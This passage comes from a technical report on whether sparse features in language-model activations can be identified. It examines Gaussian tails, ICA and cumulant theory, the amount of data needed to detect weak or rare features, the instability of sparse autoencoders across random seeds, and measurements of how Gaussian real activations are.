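For randomly chosen directions in d dimensions, the condition for one Gaussian source holds with up to d(d − 1)/2 sources, or about 8.4 million when d is 4,096. It fails with more than d(d − 1)/2 + 1 sources. At exactly d(d − 1)/2 + 1, it holds for d = 2 and d = 3. For larger d, it fails if d or d − 1 is divisible by 4, and otherwise it can either hold or fail.

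This limit applies only to the direction of the Gaussian source. In one of Wang and Seigal's examples, two non-Gaussian sources lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a Gaussian source lies along (1, 1). The same data could have come from non-Gaussian sources along the same two directions and a Gaussian source along (1, 2), because the non-Gaussian sources can include some Gaussian noise that accounts for the difference.

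If no source is Gaussian, any number of sparse features is identifiable, even a billion in 4,096 dimensions, provided they are independent and no two are parallel. Higher cumulants make this possible because they contain far more information than the covariance. The covariance matrix is a weighted sum of the matrices a_j a_jᵀ, and it can be split into such terms in many ways. The fourth cumulants of x form a table with four indices, which can usually be split into the corresponding terms in only one way. By the uniqueness result that Wang and Seigal rely on, the fourth cumulants alone can fix almost d³/24 directions in general position, or about 2.9 billion for d = 4,096. But the table would have about 12 trillion distinct entries, so this method is impractical for a large layer.

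Knowing the directions still doesn't give the value of each feature at a given token, because no matrix can invert a mixture of more features than dimensions. The activation (4, 3, 1, 1) from the earlier example is the sum of French, quotation and surname features with values 4, 2 and 1, but also of the four axis features with values 4, 3, 1 and 1. Preferring the explanation with fewer active features gives the right answer there, but in a tail with hundreds of active features, many explanations may use a similar number of features.

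### What the algorithms optimise

FastICA, the most widely used ICA algorithm, whitens the data and then looks for perpendicular directions along which the readings are as non-Gaussian as possible. One measure of non-Gaussianity is the absolute excess kurtosis. If the sources have variance 1 and excess kurtosis k_j, a reading that weights them by w_j, where the squared weights sum to 1, has excess kurtosis Σ w_j⁴ k_j. Forré proves that its absolute value is largest when all the weight is on one source, and that if every k_j is zero, the measure is zero in every direction and so cannot distinguish between them.

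Another common choice is to maximise the average of a smoothed version of −|u|, where u is the reading. At fixed variance, this favours sparse readings, which are usually close to zero and occasionally large. In the table above, this means looking for the smallest average absolute value. Hyvärinen showed in *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis* that almost any error function can be the basis of such a measure. None of these measures helps with a whitened Gaussian, because the reading has the same distribution in every direction, so each measure is the same in every direction too.

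FastICA still returns directions when its input is Gaussian. In a finite sample, some directions look slightly less Gaussian than others by chance, and the algorithm moves towards them. Hyvärinen therefore recommends rerunning it from many starting points and comparing the components found in separate datasets. Reruns on the same data only test whether the search is reliable, because they can find the same chance patterns again. Those patterns should not reappear in new data.

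A sparse autoencoder has the same problem, even though its objective is different. Suppose we rotate every encoder and decoder direction by Q, along with the decoder's offset. The new autoencoder has the same latents and squared error on Qx as the old one had on x, so its loss is the same. If x and Qx have the same distribution, the two autoencoders have the same average loss, and we can't use the data to choose between them.

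Whitened Gaussian data is rotationally symmetric, so rotating the whole dictionary does not change the loss. The angles between the dictionary's directions do affect the loss, since evenly spread directions cover the space better than clustered ones, but the best angles depend on the autoencoder rather than on what the model represents. Without whitening, the loss also favours directions of high variance. The best dictionary for Gaussian data can still depend only on the data's mean and covariance, which many different sets of features share.

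The autoencoder's latents would still fire on such data. For a Gaussian vector in 768 dimensions, the best of 16,384 random directions captures about 2% of the squared length, compared with 0.13% for a direction chosen in advance. Latents can therefore reduce the reconstruction error without matching any feature.

### Dictionaries from different seeds

If part of the data has no preferred directions, autoencoders that start from different random weights should disagree about that part. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on identical data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the latents of two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if its two encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and its two decoder directions did too. The autoencoders shared 42% of 32,000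 latents for Pythia 160M, a small open model, and 30% of 131,000 latents for the larger Llama 3 8B.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function's many local optima. This explanation doesn't require Gaussian data, since training can get stuck in a local optimum even when one dictionary is clearly best.

The results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) could fit either account. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and called a latent unstable if a similar one appeared in at most 5% of the other dictionaries. About 10% of latents were unstable. These fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable latents, and removing them hardly affected the reconstruction. Their individual directions changed from seed to seed, but together they spanned much the same subspace. A Gaussian tail would produce this pattern,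 because its covariance fixes the subspace but not the features within it.

But the same paper also reports the pattern in data without a Gaussian tail. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 features, with 8 active at a time and 20 confined to a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly. They also found the plane, but latents for the features in it reappeared in only about a quarter of the other dictionaries. On average, only 1.6 of these 20 features are active at once, and about a third of the samples contain exactly one, so their sum is far from Gaussian. Clustering the samples in which one unstable latent was active partly recovered the true directions, so the data contained information about them that the autoencoders had not used.

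The amount of disagreement also depends on the type of autoencoder. A TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the largest latents, while a JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each one. On the same GPT-2 activations, each explained 90.2% of the variance, but 11.8% of the TopK latents were unstable and only 3.8% of the JumpReLU latents. An older design that penalizes the sum of the latents explained 85.6% of the variance with 0.6% of its latents unstable, while a TopK autoencoder explained 86.2% with 5.3% unstable. If missing information in the data caused all the disagreement, a different training method could reduce it only by using fewer latents for the ambiguous part, which seems unlikely when the variance explained is the same.

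A Gaussian tail would therefore make seeds disagree, but disagreement is poor evidence that such a tail exists. Agreement is more informative, because a direction that keeps reappearing from different random starts probably isn't in a part of the data with full rotational symmetry. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that were stable across seeds collapsed, yet an automated test still gave many latents high interpretability scores.

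### Cramér's theorem and the strong claim

A finite sum of independent on/off features is never exactly Gaussian. If the tail of weak features were exactly Gaussian, those features would be hidden from every method that relies on non-Gaussianity. Cramér's theorem (1936) rules this out, because it shows that if the sum of two independent variables is Gaussian, both variables are Gaussian, and on/off features are not. When the features have bounded values, a simpler argument is that their sum has a maximum and a Gaussian doesn't.

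Forré calls a variable *Gaussian-free* if it can't be written as another variable plus independent Gaussian noise. Any variable with a lower limit is Gaussian-free, and so is a compound Poisson sum with finite λ. A tail with a million active features per token therefore has no Gaussian component, though it may be indistinguishable from a Gaussian in practice.

Together with the overcomplete theorem, this means that the distribution of activations determines the direction of every weak feature if there are finitely many features, they are independent, and no two are parallel. The distribution stops determining these directions only in the limit as λ grows without bound while the variance stays fixed.

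The practical obstacle is the amount of data needed. A feature with firing rate p and amplitude ratio t adds about pt³ to the skewness along its own direction and about pt⁴ to the excess kurtosis. If it fires on one token in a hundred with t = 0.2, these contributions are 0.00008 and 0.000016. Halving t divides them by 8 and 16. Two quite different dictionaries with the same covariance may therefore produce distributions too similar to distinguish with any realistic sample.

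The strong claim can also fail, even for an exact Gaussian, when the sources are correlated over time. *Fast ICA by a fixed-point algorithm that maximizes non-Gaussianity* (Hyvärinen, Roberts and Everson, 2014) states that estimation without non-Gaussianity is impossible unless the sources have time-dependences. The theorems above treat each activation as a separate draw, but text comes in order, and a feature for French should persist across more tokens than one for surnames. Suppose there are d whitened Gaussian sources and source i has correlation ρ_i between neighbouring tokens. The covariance between neighbouring activations is then Q diag(ρ₁, …, ρ_d) Qᵀ, where the columns of Q are the feature directions. If all the ρ_i differ, these directions are the matrix's eigenvectors, so the rotation is no longer arbitrary. This simple method fails when there are more features than dimensions,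 because the directions can't all be perpendicular.

### Strong features in Gaussian noise

Now add the strong features back:

x = As + e,

where s contains the strong features and e is the tail, treated as exactly Gaussian and independent of s. All cumulants of a Gaussian above the second are zero. Since the cumulants of independent variables add, the third and higher cumulants of x are exactly those of the strong features. The tail changes the covariance and nothing else.

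Suppose a strong feature fires on one token in a hundred, at five times the tail's standard deviation. In units where the tail has variance 1, the feature's fourth cumulant is about 6 and the excess kurtosis along its direction is nearly 4. Doubling the tail's variance leaves the fourth cumulant at about 6, but the excess kurtosis drops to just over 1 because the total variance is larger. The feature becomes harder to detect in a finite sample, but its direction remains identifiable.

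Forré proves in general that if the strong sources are independent and non-Gaussian and no two of their directions are parallel, the distribution of x determines the number of strong sources and their directions. This holds even when there are more sources than dimensions, and the noise can have any covariance. A Gaussian tail could therefore explain why a method misses the weak features in the tail, but not why it misses a strong feature when it has enough data.

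The distributions of the strong features' values are harder to recover. A source that is always 1 or −1, observed with Gaussian noise, gives the same data as a source that already includes the noise. Requiring the sources to be Gaussian-free removes this ambiguity, and features that are never negative always meet this requirement. But Forré's theorem for this case also requires linearly independent directions, so it covers at most d strong features.

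Identifiability also doesn't guarantee that a standard algorithm will find the right directions. FastICA whitens with the total covariance, including the tail's. Unless the tail's covariance has a suitable shape, the strong features are not perpendicular after whitening. FastICA restricts its estimates to perpendicular directions, so they can be slightly wrong even with unlimited data.

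## How strong must a feature be to be found in finite data?

With unlimited text, the distribution of activations would determine the direction of every weak feature, provided the features are independent. To be found in a finite sample, a feature must also have an effect on the activation distribution that is larger than the sample's chance variation. That effect depends mostly on the amplitude ratio t, and it shrinks much faster than t.

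### The p·t⁴ rule

The easiest case is an observer who already knows a feature's direction and only wants to confirm that something non-Gaussian lies along it. Measure the reading in units of the standard deviation of everything else along that direction, and treat everything else as Gaussian. The reading is then g on most tokens and g + t on a fraction p of them, where g is a standard Gaussian variable. If p is small, the variance is about 1 + pt². The Gaussian part has no fourth cumulant, so the feature supplies all of it, about pt⁴. Dividing by the squared variance gives

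excess kurtosis along the feature's direction ≈ pt⁴ / (1 + pt²)².

For a weak feature pt² is tiny, so this reduces to the pt⁴ given earlier.

Jin, Starck and colleagues faced the same problem in *Cosmological non-Gaussian Signature Detection*, when they looked for traces of cosmic strings (hypothetical defects left over from the early universe) in the microwave background, which is Gaussian in the simplest theories. In their model, the map's excess kurtosis is the strings' excess kurtosis times the square of their share of the variance, as in the earlier formula for features of unequal size. Their simulated strings had an excess kurtosis of 27 over 59,536 image coefficients, so strings that supplied 5% of the variance would give the whole map an excess kurtosis of 0.05² × 27, or about 0.07.

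An excess kurtosis of 0.07 is noticeable only if it is large compared with the sampling error. The measured excess kurtosis of N independent Gaussian readings varies around zero with a standard error of √(24/N). For the map this is 0.02, so the strings' excess kurtosis is 3.4 standard errors above zero. Someone studying activations will usually test many directions and should therefore require a larger deviation, about five standard errors. The number of tokens needed is then 600 divided by the square of the excess kurtosis.

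The skewness along the feature's direction is pt³/(1 + pt²)^(3/2), with a standard error of √(6/N). The table gives both measures for a feature that fires on one token in a thousand.

| t | Excess kurtosis | Tokens needed | Firings among them | Skewness | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 600 million | 600,000 | 0.0010 | 150 million |
| 2 | 0.016 | 2.4 million | 2,400 | 0.0080 | 2.4 million |
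| 3 | 0.080 | 95,000 | 95 | 0.027 | 210,000 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1,700 | 2 | 0.12 | 10,000 |

The number of tokens needed to find a feature grows as 1/t⁸, so in a finite dataset, features abruptly become undetectable as t falls. Reducing t from 3 to 1 multiplies the number of tokens needed by more than 6,000.

Skewness needs fewer tokens than excess kurtosis when t is small because it falls only as the third power of t. The ratio is about t²/4, so both need about the same number at t = 2. For a feature with p = 0.01 and t = 0.2, skewness needs roughly 25 billion tokens and excess kurtosis more than 2 trillion. The feature also shifts the mean by pt and raises the variance by about pt². These effects are larger than those on skewness and excess kurtosis, but an observer can use them only by knowing what the mean and variance would have been without the feature.

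The estimate of 1,700 tokens for t = 5 is too low, because a sample of that size contains fewer than two firings on average, and 18% of such samples contain none. The standard error of √(24/N) only describes how far the measured kurtosis of pure noise varies from zero. When the feature is present, the measured kurtosis also varies with the number of firings in the sample, which is Np on average. Limiting the variation in that number to 20% takes about 25 firings, or 25,000 tokens. At this firing rate, the number of firings limits detection more than the noise does once t exceeds about 3.5. Above that value, a stronger feature is hardly any easier to confirm, and the number of tokens needed depends on 1/p alone.

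### The best test along a known direction

Kurtosis and skewness are only two of the tests an observer could use. Yuri Ingster worked out what the best possible test can do, and Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, restate his result in a convenient form. Either all N readings are standard Gaussian, or a small fraction p of them have their mean shifted by t. Write p = N^(−β) and t = √(2r ln N). As N grows, the two cases become perfectly distinguishable if r lies above the following boundary, and completely indistinguishable if it lies below:

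- r = β − ½, for β between ½ and ¾
- r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between ¾ and 1

The first line is the same as t² = ln(1/(Np²)). The table gives the boundary for a billion tokens alongside the t at which excess kurtosis would reach five standard errors.

| Firing rate p | Firings in a billion tokens | Smallest detectable t, best test | Smallest t for kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
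| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 3.4 | 9.4 |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 4.3 | 17 |

The two columns use different standards, since the boundary marks where detection first becomes possible and five standard errors is a demanding threshold. Even so, kurtosis is clearly a poor tool for very rare features, because the evidence for them is in the extreme readings and kurtosis averages over all the readings.

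In a billion tokens, a feature with t = 3.5 that fires once in a million tokens adds 0.00015 to the excess kurtosis, which is one standard error. But Gaussian noise alone would give about 19 readings above 5.5, and the feature adds about 23 more, which is five standard errors. Donoho and Jin's test, *higher criticism*, compares the counts above many thresholds with the counts expected from noise and takes the largest discrepancy. They prove that it succeeds everywhere above the boundary, without requiring p or t as inputs. For β above ¾, which covers the last two rows of the table, using only the largest reading works just as well in the limit.

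The choice between kurtosis and extreme readings can also depend on the sample size. Jin and colleagues cite a proof about large samples in which a faint symmetric signal is mixed into every reading. Kurtosis is the best test if the signal's eighth moment is finite, and the largest reading is best if the signal has a power-law tail so heavy that the eighth moment is infinite. The cosmic string signal they studied appeared to have an infinite eighth moment, but kurtosis detected it at least as well as the largest reading in every band they tested. In one band, kurtosis could detect the strings when they supplied 8.0% of the variance, compared with 8.8% for the largest reading and 9.2% for higher criticism. The large-sample result did not hold at this sample size because the signal's kurtosis was so large.

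With a billion tokens, β is below ½ for features that occur more often than about once in 30,000 tokens, and simple averages are enough to tell the two cases apart. But this assumes that the observer knows the exact distribution of the noise, including its mean. In a language model the observer doesn't know this, so skewness is the lowest moment that provides usable evidence of a common weak feature.

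The assumption of exactly Gaussian noise matters for rare features too. Suppose the noise has an excess kurtosis of 0.01, as a sum of equal features does when a hundred of them are active at once. The expected number of readings above 5.5 would then rise from 19 to about 26, an increase nearly a third as large as the feature's own contribution. The 0.01 is also far larger than the 0.00015 that the feature adds to the excess kurtosis. An observer therefore has to compare a feature's direction with other directions rather than with a perfect Gaussian.

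### Searching for the direction

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the feature's direction. Someone searching for unknown features has to compare every direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, and some directions will look non-Gaussian by chance.

A simple construction shows how bad this can be. Take N whitened activations that are pure Gaussian noise in d dimensions, pick any one of them and choose the direction that points straight at it. The length of that activation is about √d, so the reading at its token is √d and the fourth power of the reading is d². Averaged over the sample, this single token adds

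d²/N

to the fourth moment. For d = 4,096 and a million tokens, it adds 17. The feature with t = 5 in the first table has an excess kurtosis of 0.59, so a search for the highest kurtosis would prefer any of a million meaningless directions.

Bringing d²/N down to 0.59 takes 28 million tokens, whereas 25,000 were enough when the direction was known. The number of tokens needed rises to about 210 million for t = 3 and about 17 billion for t = 1.

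Auddy and Yuan (2023), in *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis*, prove a theorem that fits this calculation. It covers d independent sources in d dimensions, with excess kurtosis bounded away from zero. If the number of samples N is smaller than some constant times d², the direction with the highest sample kurtosis is nearly perpendicular to every true source direction. A better algorithm for finding the maximum wouldn't help, because the maximum itself is in the wrong direction. Auddy and Yuan avoid this problem by replacing the plain average of fourth powers with an estimate less sensitive to extreme values.

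Users of *projection pursuit*, the search for unusual-looking directions, have long known that it can find patterns in noise. Cui and Zhou (2019), in *Projection Pursuit with Applications to scRNA Sequencing Data*, summarise a theorem of Bickel, Kur and Nadler: when dimensions far outnumber samples, almost any distribution with mean zero can be matched by projecting the data onto some direction. Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, give an exact example for searches for the lowest kurtosis. If the signal-free part of the space has at least about as many dimensions as there are samples, the data have an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible, along some direction in it, although the true value there is zero.

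Checking the result on new data exposes such a direction but, as Grozavescu and Girolami point out, doesn't find the correct one. Searching fewer dimensions helps. They prove that a number of samples proportional to the dimension of the searched space, divided by the squared excess kurtosis, is enough up to logarithmic and model-dependent factors. If the signal lies in a known subspace, the search can be limited to that subspace.

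Their experiments also show that finding slightly weaker signals takes much more data. A signal's excess kurtosis, the counterpart of t, scales as the fourth power of its gain, so the number of samples needed to find it should grow as the eighth power of 1/gain. When the correct subspace was known, 64 times as many samples lowered the weakest gain they could find by a factor of 1.8 in one setting and 2.2 in another, while the eighth-power rule predicts 1.7. The prediction for the number of searched dimensions was less accurate. The weakest findable gain should have grown as that number to the power 1/8, but the measured exponent was 0.33.

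### What search algorithms need

A direction can also be detectable in principle even though no practical algorithm can find it. The table lists results for sources with a moderate, fixed excess kurtosis. They show how the number of samples needed grows with d but omit constant and logarithmic factors, so the last column only indicates orders of magnitude.

| Method | Samples needed | For d = 4,096 |
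|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computation | d | 4 thousand |
| Best known practical algorithms | d² | 17 million |
| FastICA from a random start | d⁴ | 280 trillion |

The first two rows come from Auddy and Yuan. Their method that needs only about d samples estimates the kurtosis along exponentially many directions in d, which is infeasible when d is in the thousands. They also prove that every algorithm whose output is a low-degree polynomial of the data needs about d² samples. This class includes many common methods, and theorists often treat its limits as a guide to what any fast algorithm can do, although nobody has proved that the limits apply to all fast algorithms.

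The third row comes from Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*. They hid one non-Gaussian direction in otherwise Gaussian data and ran FastICA from random starting points. With d² samples, the estimate stayed about as far from the hidden direction as a random guess, but with d⁴ samples FastICA found the direction within a few steps. They prove that FastICA needs at least on the order of d⁴ samples in their model, while stochastic gradient descent can succeed with on the order of d² if the objective is smoothed in a way that depends on the data.

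A random start is poor in high dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.06 with the nearest of 4,096 perpendicular source directions. Auddy and Yuan show that finding a substantially better start by chance takes exponentially many attempts. They propose a different starting procedure that lets FastICA succeed with about d² samples.

Finding a feature can take fewer samples in real data than in these models. On patches of ImageNet photographs, Ricci and colleagues found that FastICA recovered a non-Gaussian direction with a number of samples proportional to d². They attribute this to the strong non-Gaussianity of natural images. Strong non-Gaussianity may also make strong features in a language model easier to find, but weak features by definition lack it.

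For weak features, the requirement also depends on how far from Gaussian the reading is. Dudeja and Hsu (2022), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Tensor PCA and Related Problems via Communication Complexity*, study data that are Gaussian except along one direction, where the first moment to differ from a Gaussian's is the k-th, by an amount δ. They describe three ranges:

- If Nδ² is well below d, no method can find the direction.
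- If Nδ² is between d and d^(k/2), exhaustive methods can find it, but no fast one is known.
- If Nδ² is above d^(k/2), fast algorithms exist.

A symmetric source has k = 4, so fast algorithms need about d²/κ² samples, where κ is its excess kurtosis. An on/off feature is skewed, so k = 3 and the requirement is d^1.5 divided by the squared skewness. For the feature with p = 0.001 and t = 1, skewness revealed it in 150 million tokens when the direction was known. If the direction is unknown, the formulas give about 4 billion tokens for an exhaustive search, 260 billion for a fast algorithm, and about 17 trillion for a fast algorithm that uses only kurtosis. The last estimate applies to FastICA, because its standard measures treat positive and negative readings alike and so don't detect skewness.

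Dudeja and Hsu mention an exception for discrete hidden values, such as a feature that is exactly 0 or 1 with no noise along its direction. In that case, special algorithms can find the direction from only d + 1 samples. These algorithms stop working when the values are smoothly spread out, as they are for a feature surrounded by a near-Gaussian tail.

None of these results is about sparse autoencoders. The closest is another theorem by Dudeja and Hsu, which applies to any procedure that makes repeated passes over the data with limited memory, including gradient descent. For k = 3, the product of Nδ², the number of passes and the number of bits of memory must reach about d², or 17 million. An autoencoder with 16,384 latents on a 4,096-dimensional layer has about 134 million weights, so its memory alone exceeds this. The theorem also requires δ to be far smaller than in the examples here.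 It therefore leaves open whether an autoencoder could find weak features with less data than FastICA.

### Crowding

So far we have considered a single feature against a Gaussian background. In superposition, other features make up that background, and their number limits how much any one feature can stand out.

Suppose n independent features of equal size a and firing rate p have random directions in d dimensions. Along feature i's direction, the feature itself contributes pa² to the variance. Every other feature overlaps with this direction a little, with an average squared overlap of 1/d and an average fourth power of about 3/d². The variance is therefore pa²(1 + n/d) and the fourth cumulant is pa⁴(1 + 3n/d²), which gives

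excess kurtosis along a feature's own direction = (1/p)(1 + 3n/d²) / (1 + n/d)².

Along a generic direction, which belongs to no feature, the two 1s inside the brackets disappear. The result is 3/(np), which is the 3/λ we found earlier for random projections. The table uses d = 4,096 and p = 0.001.

| Number of features n | Active at once, λ | Amplitude ratio t | Excess, own direction | Excess, generic direction |
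|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 20 | 85 | 0.3 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 0.03 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.020 | 0.003 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 0.64 | 0.00047 | 0.00030 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 0.20 | 0.000032 | 0.000030 |

When the number of features n is much larger than d, the excess kurtosis along a feature's own direction is about 1 + d²/(3n) times that along a generic direction, regardless of the firing rate. This ratio is 2 with d²/3 features (5.6 million) and 4/3 with d² features (17 million). With more features than that, the difference soon becomes negligible.

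This crowding limit is gradual, because the difference between the two excesses, d²/(pn²), shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero. The difference equals pt⁴, since t = √(d/λ) when all the features are the same size. The p·t⁴ rule therefore still gives how many tokens are needed to see the difference along a known direction. A million features need about 2 million tokens, and ten million features need about 21 billion, or 10,000 times as many, so the features may be hidden in practice well before n reaches d². The formula for t also shows that equal features have t below 1 when more than d of them are active at once.

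Methods that work with the whole table of fourth cumulants have a similar limit. Auddy and Yuan describe one that rearranges the table into a d² × d² matrix. Feature i contributes a multiple of vᵢvᵢᵀ to this matrix, where vᵢ lists all the products of pairs of entries of wᵢ. Because the product of entries 1 and 2 equals the product of entries 2 and 1, these lists span at most d(d + 1)/2 dimensions, or about 8.4 million. With more features than that, the lists can't all be linearly independent, so the matrix no longer has a separate dimension for each feature.

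Wang and Seigal prove that the second and fourth cumulants determine every direction for almost the same number of sources, up to d(d − 1)/2, if the directions are general, one source is Gaussian and the rest have nonzero fourth cumulants. If no source is Gaussian, the exact fourth cumulants would still determine the directions of up to the 2.9 billion features mentioned earlier. But beyond a few million features, rearranging the cumulants into a matrix wouldn't separate them. Cumulants estimated from any realistic sample would also be much too rough.

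Equal sizes and random directions are the simplest assumptions, but a trained model need not satisfy them exactly. A feature several times larger than the rest has a larger t, and would stand out among any number of other features that left t above about 3. Training could also make the directions overlap less than random ones, but when there are many times more features than dimensions, the average squared overlap can't fall much below 1/d.

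### Drowned features and unseen features

Weak features are hidden by the activity around them, and rare features occur too few times to be found. Two features from the beginning of the report illustrate how these problems differ. Feature A fires on one token in a million with t = 20, and feature B fires on three tokens in ten with t = 0.2.

A fires once per million tokens on average, and 37% of million-token samples contain no firings. One firing is not enough to find A's direction, because A contributes a vector of length 20, while the rest of the activation has length about 64 in a whitened layer of 4,096 dimensions. Averaging over m firings reduces the length of the rest to about 64/√m. An average over 44 firings has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with A's direction, so even an observer who could recognise every firing would need about 44 million tokens to estimate the direction this accurately.

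Feature B fires 300,000 times in a million tokens, but its skewness is only about 0.0007. Detecting that skewness at five standard errors takes 340 million tokens if the direction is known, and 100 million of those contain B. If the direction is unknown, the formula for fast algorithms gives about 600 billion tokens.

More text makes A much easier to find, and well-chosen text helps even more. If A responds to an obscure branch of chemistry, a collection of chemistry papers might raise its firing rate from one in a million to one in a thousand and reduce the number of tokens needed a thousandfold. B is already so common that choosing the text can't help much, but reducing the noise from everything else would. Halving the standard deviation of that noise doubles t, which divides the number of tokens needed by 64 for skewness and by 256 for kurtosis. An observer can remove some of the noise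 by subtracting known strong features, but the other weak features remain, and they may make up most of it.

A larger dictionary has room for A once the text contains enough firings. It does nothing to strengthen the evidence about B's direction.

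## How Gaussian are real language model activations?

The same activations can look almost perfectly Gaussian or extremely non-Gaussian, depending on the directions we project them onto. Random directions usually give bell curves, while the directions that ICA and sparse autoencoders find do not. We would expect this if a few strong features stood out from a large tail of weak ones, but also if there were no such tail.

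### The coordinates of an activation

The easiest check is to plot a histogram of an activation's coordinates, either at one token or pooled over several. Most of these measurements concern the *residual stream*, the running vector that each layer of a transformer adds to, which is unrelated to the SAE residual. In 2023, Conjecture's *Basic facts about language model internals* described such histograms for GPT-2 models as nearly Gaussian with outliers. The outliers can be extreme. *DartQuant* (2025) found an excess kurtosis of 88 in a sample of 1,000 activations from Llama 2 7B.

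Rotating the coordinate system removes most of the outliers. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, measured the kurtosis across the 1,280 coordinates of single activations in a 200-million-parameter model. The kurtosis was far above the Gaussian value, but a fixed random rotation brought it almost exactly to that value. They suspect that the outliers come from the Adam optimiser, which adjusts each coordinate separately during training.

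Engineers use such rotations to store activations with fewer bits. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, studied the inputs to individual weight matrices in five models. For one type of matrix, the inputs had an excess kurtosis between 222 and 1,138. They then applied a Hadamard rotation, which replaces each coordinate with a signed sum of all the coordinates. This brought the excess kurtosis to between −0.25 and −0.06, except in one model where they mixed the coordinates only in blocks. After a full rotation, the largest coordinate was 3.5 to 3.9 times the root mean square, about what a few thousand Gaussian draws would give.

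These bell curves don't show how many features are active. If a single feature is active and has a random direction, the activation is a multiple of that direction, whose coordinates look like independent Gaussian draws, so the histogram is a bell curve even though λ = 1. Outliers in particular coordinates don't show the number of active features either, since a rotation removes them without changing the features.

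### Random directions

The 1/λ rule is about a different histogram, which shows the readings along one direction across many tokens. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) checked its shape in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* because their formula for predicting how many latents of a new autoencoder will never fire assumes Gaussian readings. They examined 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, vision, protein and genomic models, and found excess kurtosis below about 0.3 in most of them.

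One exception was layer 29 of ESM3, a protein model, where the excess kurtosis was 1.11. Along a typical random direction in that layer, the largest of 100,000 readings was 8.0 standard deviations from the centre, compared with 4.3 for Gaussian data.

For independent features of equal size, an excess kurtosis of 0.3 would mean that about ten were active at once. But *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that activation lengths vary little between tokens in seven models with 2,304 to 8,192 dimensions. With so many dimensions and so little variation in length, the Diaconis–Freedman effect can produce bell curves whatever the features are.

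### The directions that ICA and autoencoders find

Liu and Han compared random directions with learned ones in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. For each layer, they recorded the residual stream at one million token positions in Pile-10k, a collection of varied documents. They divided every activation by its length, because a few very long activations otherwise made FastICA slow or unstable. They then measured the excess kurtosis along 32,768 random directions per layer, the decoder directions of public sparse autoencoders, and the directions that FastICA found.

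In all three models, the random directions were close to Gaussian, the autoencoder directions were less Gaussian, and the ICA directions were the least Gaussian. Liu and Han plot the medians for each layer without giving the numbers, but they list the excess kurtosis of 150 randomly chosen ICA components in a table. By my count, the values range from −1.1 to 298, with a median of about 20.

Dividing each activation by its length almost guarantees the result for random directions, because it removes most of the variation in length that would give the projections excess kurtosis. Subtracting the mean can bring some of that variation back, but a layer with only one active feature per token could still pass this test.

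The ICA directions also had the highest kurtosis, as expected, because FastICA had searched for non-Gaussian directions. The autoencoder result is more informative because autoencoder training doesn't reward kurtosis directly, and the Gemma autoencoders were trained on billions of tokens rather than on this sample. If activations were exactly Gaussian, the autoencoders' decoder directions would have an excess kurtosis of zero, like any other directions.

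The listed values also indicate how strong the features behind ICA components are. Suppose a component follows a single on/off feature with firing rate p, and everything else along its direction is Gaussian. If the feature supplies a share s of the variance, the excess kurtosis is κ = s²/p and the amplitude ratio satisfies

t² = s / (p(1 − s)) = κ / (s(1 − s)).

Since s(1 − s) is never more than ¼, t is at least 2√κ. A component with an excess kurtosis of 20 therefore needs a feature with t of at least about 9. If the feature's size varies as much as in *SynthSAEBench*, the minimum is about 5. A feature with t = 0.2 can't produce an excess kurtosis above 0.01, however often it fires. Most ICA components must therefore reflect strong features, so finding these components is little evidence about whether weak features exist.

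### Local patterns and broad context

Liu and Han asked expert annotators to label the 150 components, 50 from each model. The annotators looked at the tokens with the highest scores and tried their own prompts. They gave 142 components a usable label, 127 of them with high confidence. The largest group, with 54 components, responded mainly to particular words.

The paper also measured how much context each component needs. For the tokens with the strongest scores, the model received only the last few tokens of the text, starting with one and adding more, up to 11, until the component was again among the 15 strongest with its original sign. The average number of tokens needed is the component's *effective receptive field*. Its rank correlation with excess kurtosis was between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models, so the least Gaussian components tended to need the least context.

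| Component's label | Model | Tokens needed | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "after" | GPT-2 Small | 1.0 | 298 |
| Gaming language | GPT-2 Small | 3.2 | 31 |
| Study protocols | Qwen 3.5 2B | 3.5 | 46 |
| Cryptography and computer security | Gemma 2 2B | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Immigration policy | Gemma 2 2B | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Repetition with increasing numbers | Gemma 2 2B | 9.2 | 35 |

Among the Gemma components with high-confidence labels, the 16 that needed only one token have a median excess kurtosis of about 42. The 14 that needed more than four tokens have a median of about 8. The last row of the table shows that the pattern has exceptions.

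The 1/p rule suggests one reason for the correlation. A feature for a word is on only at that word, while a feature for a topic can stay on for a whole passage and so may have a higher firing rate. An on/off feature that is active on about 21% of tokens has zero excess kurtosis however strong it is, so it would show up in the skewness but not in the kurtosis.

A search for the least Gaussian directions therefore favours local token patterns and may miss broad contextual features. FastICA can still return these features when it finds as many components as there are dimensions, but the data contain less information for separating them from one another. A direction that looks Gaussian could contain hundreds of weak features, or one strong feature that is active much of the time.

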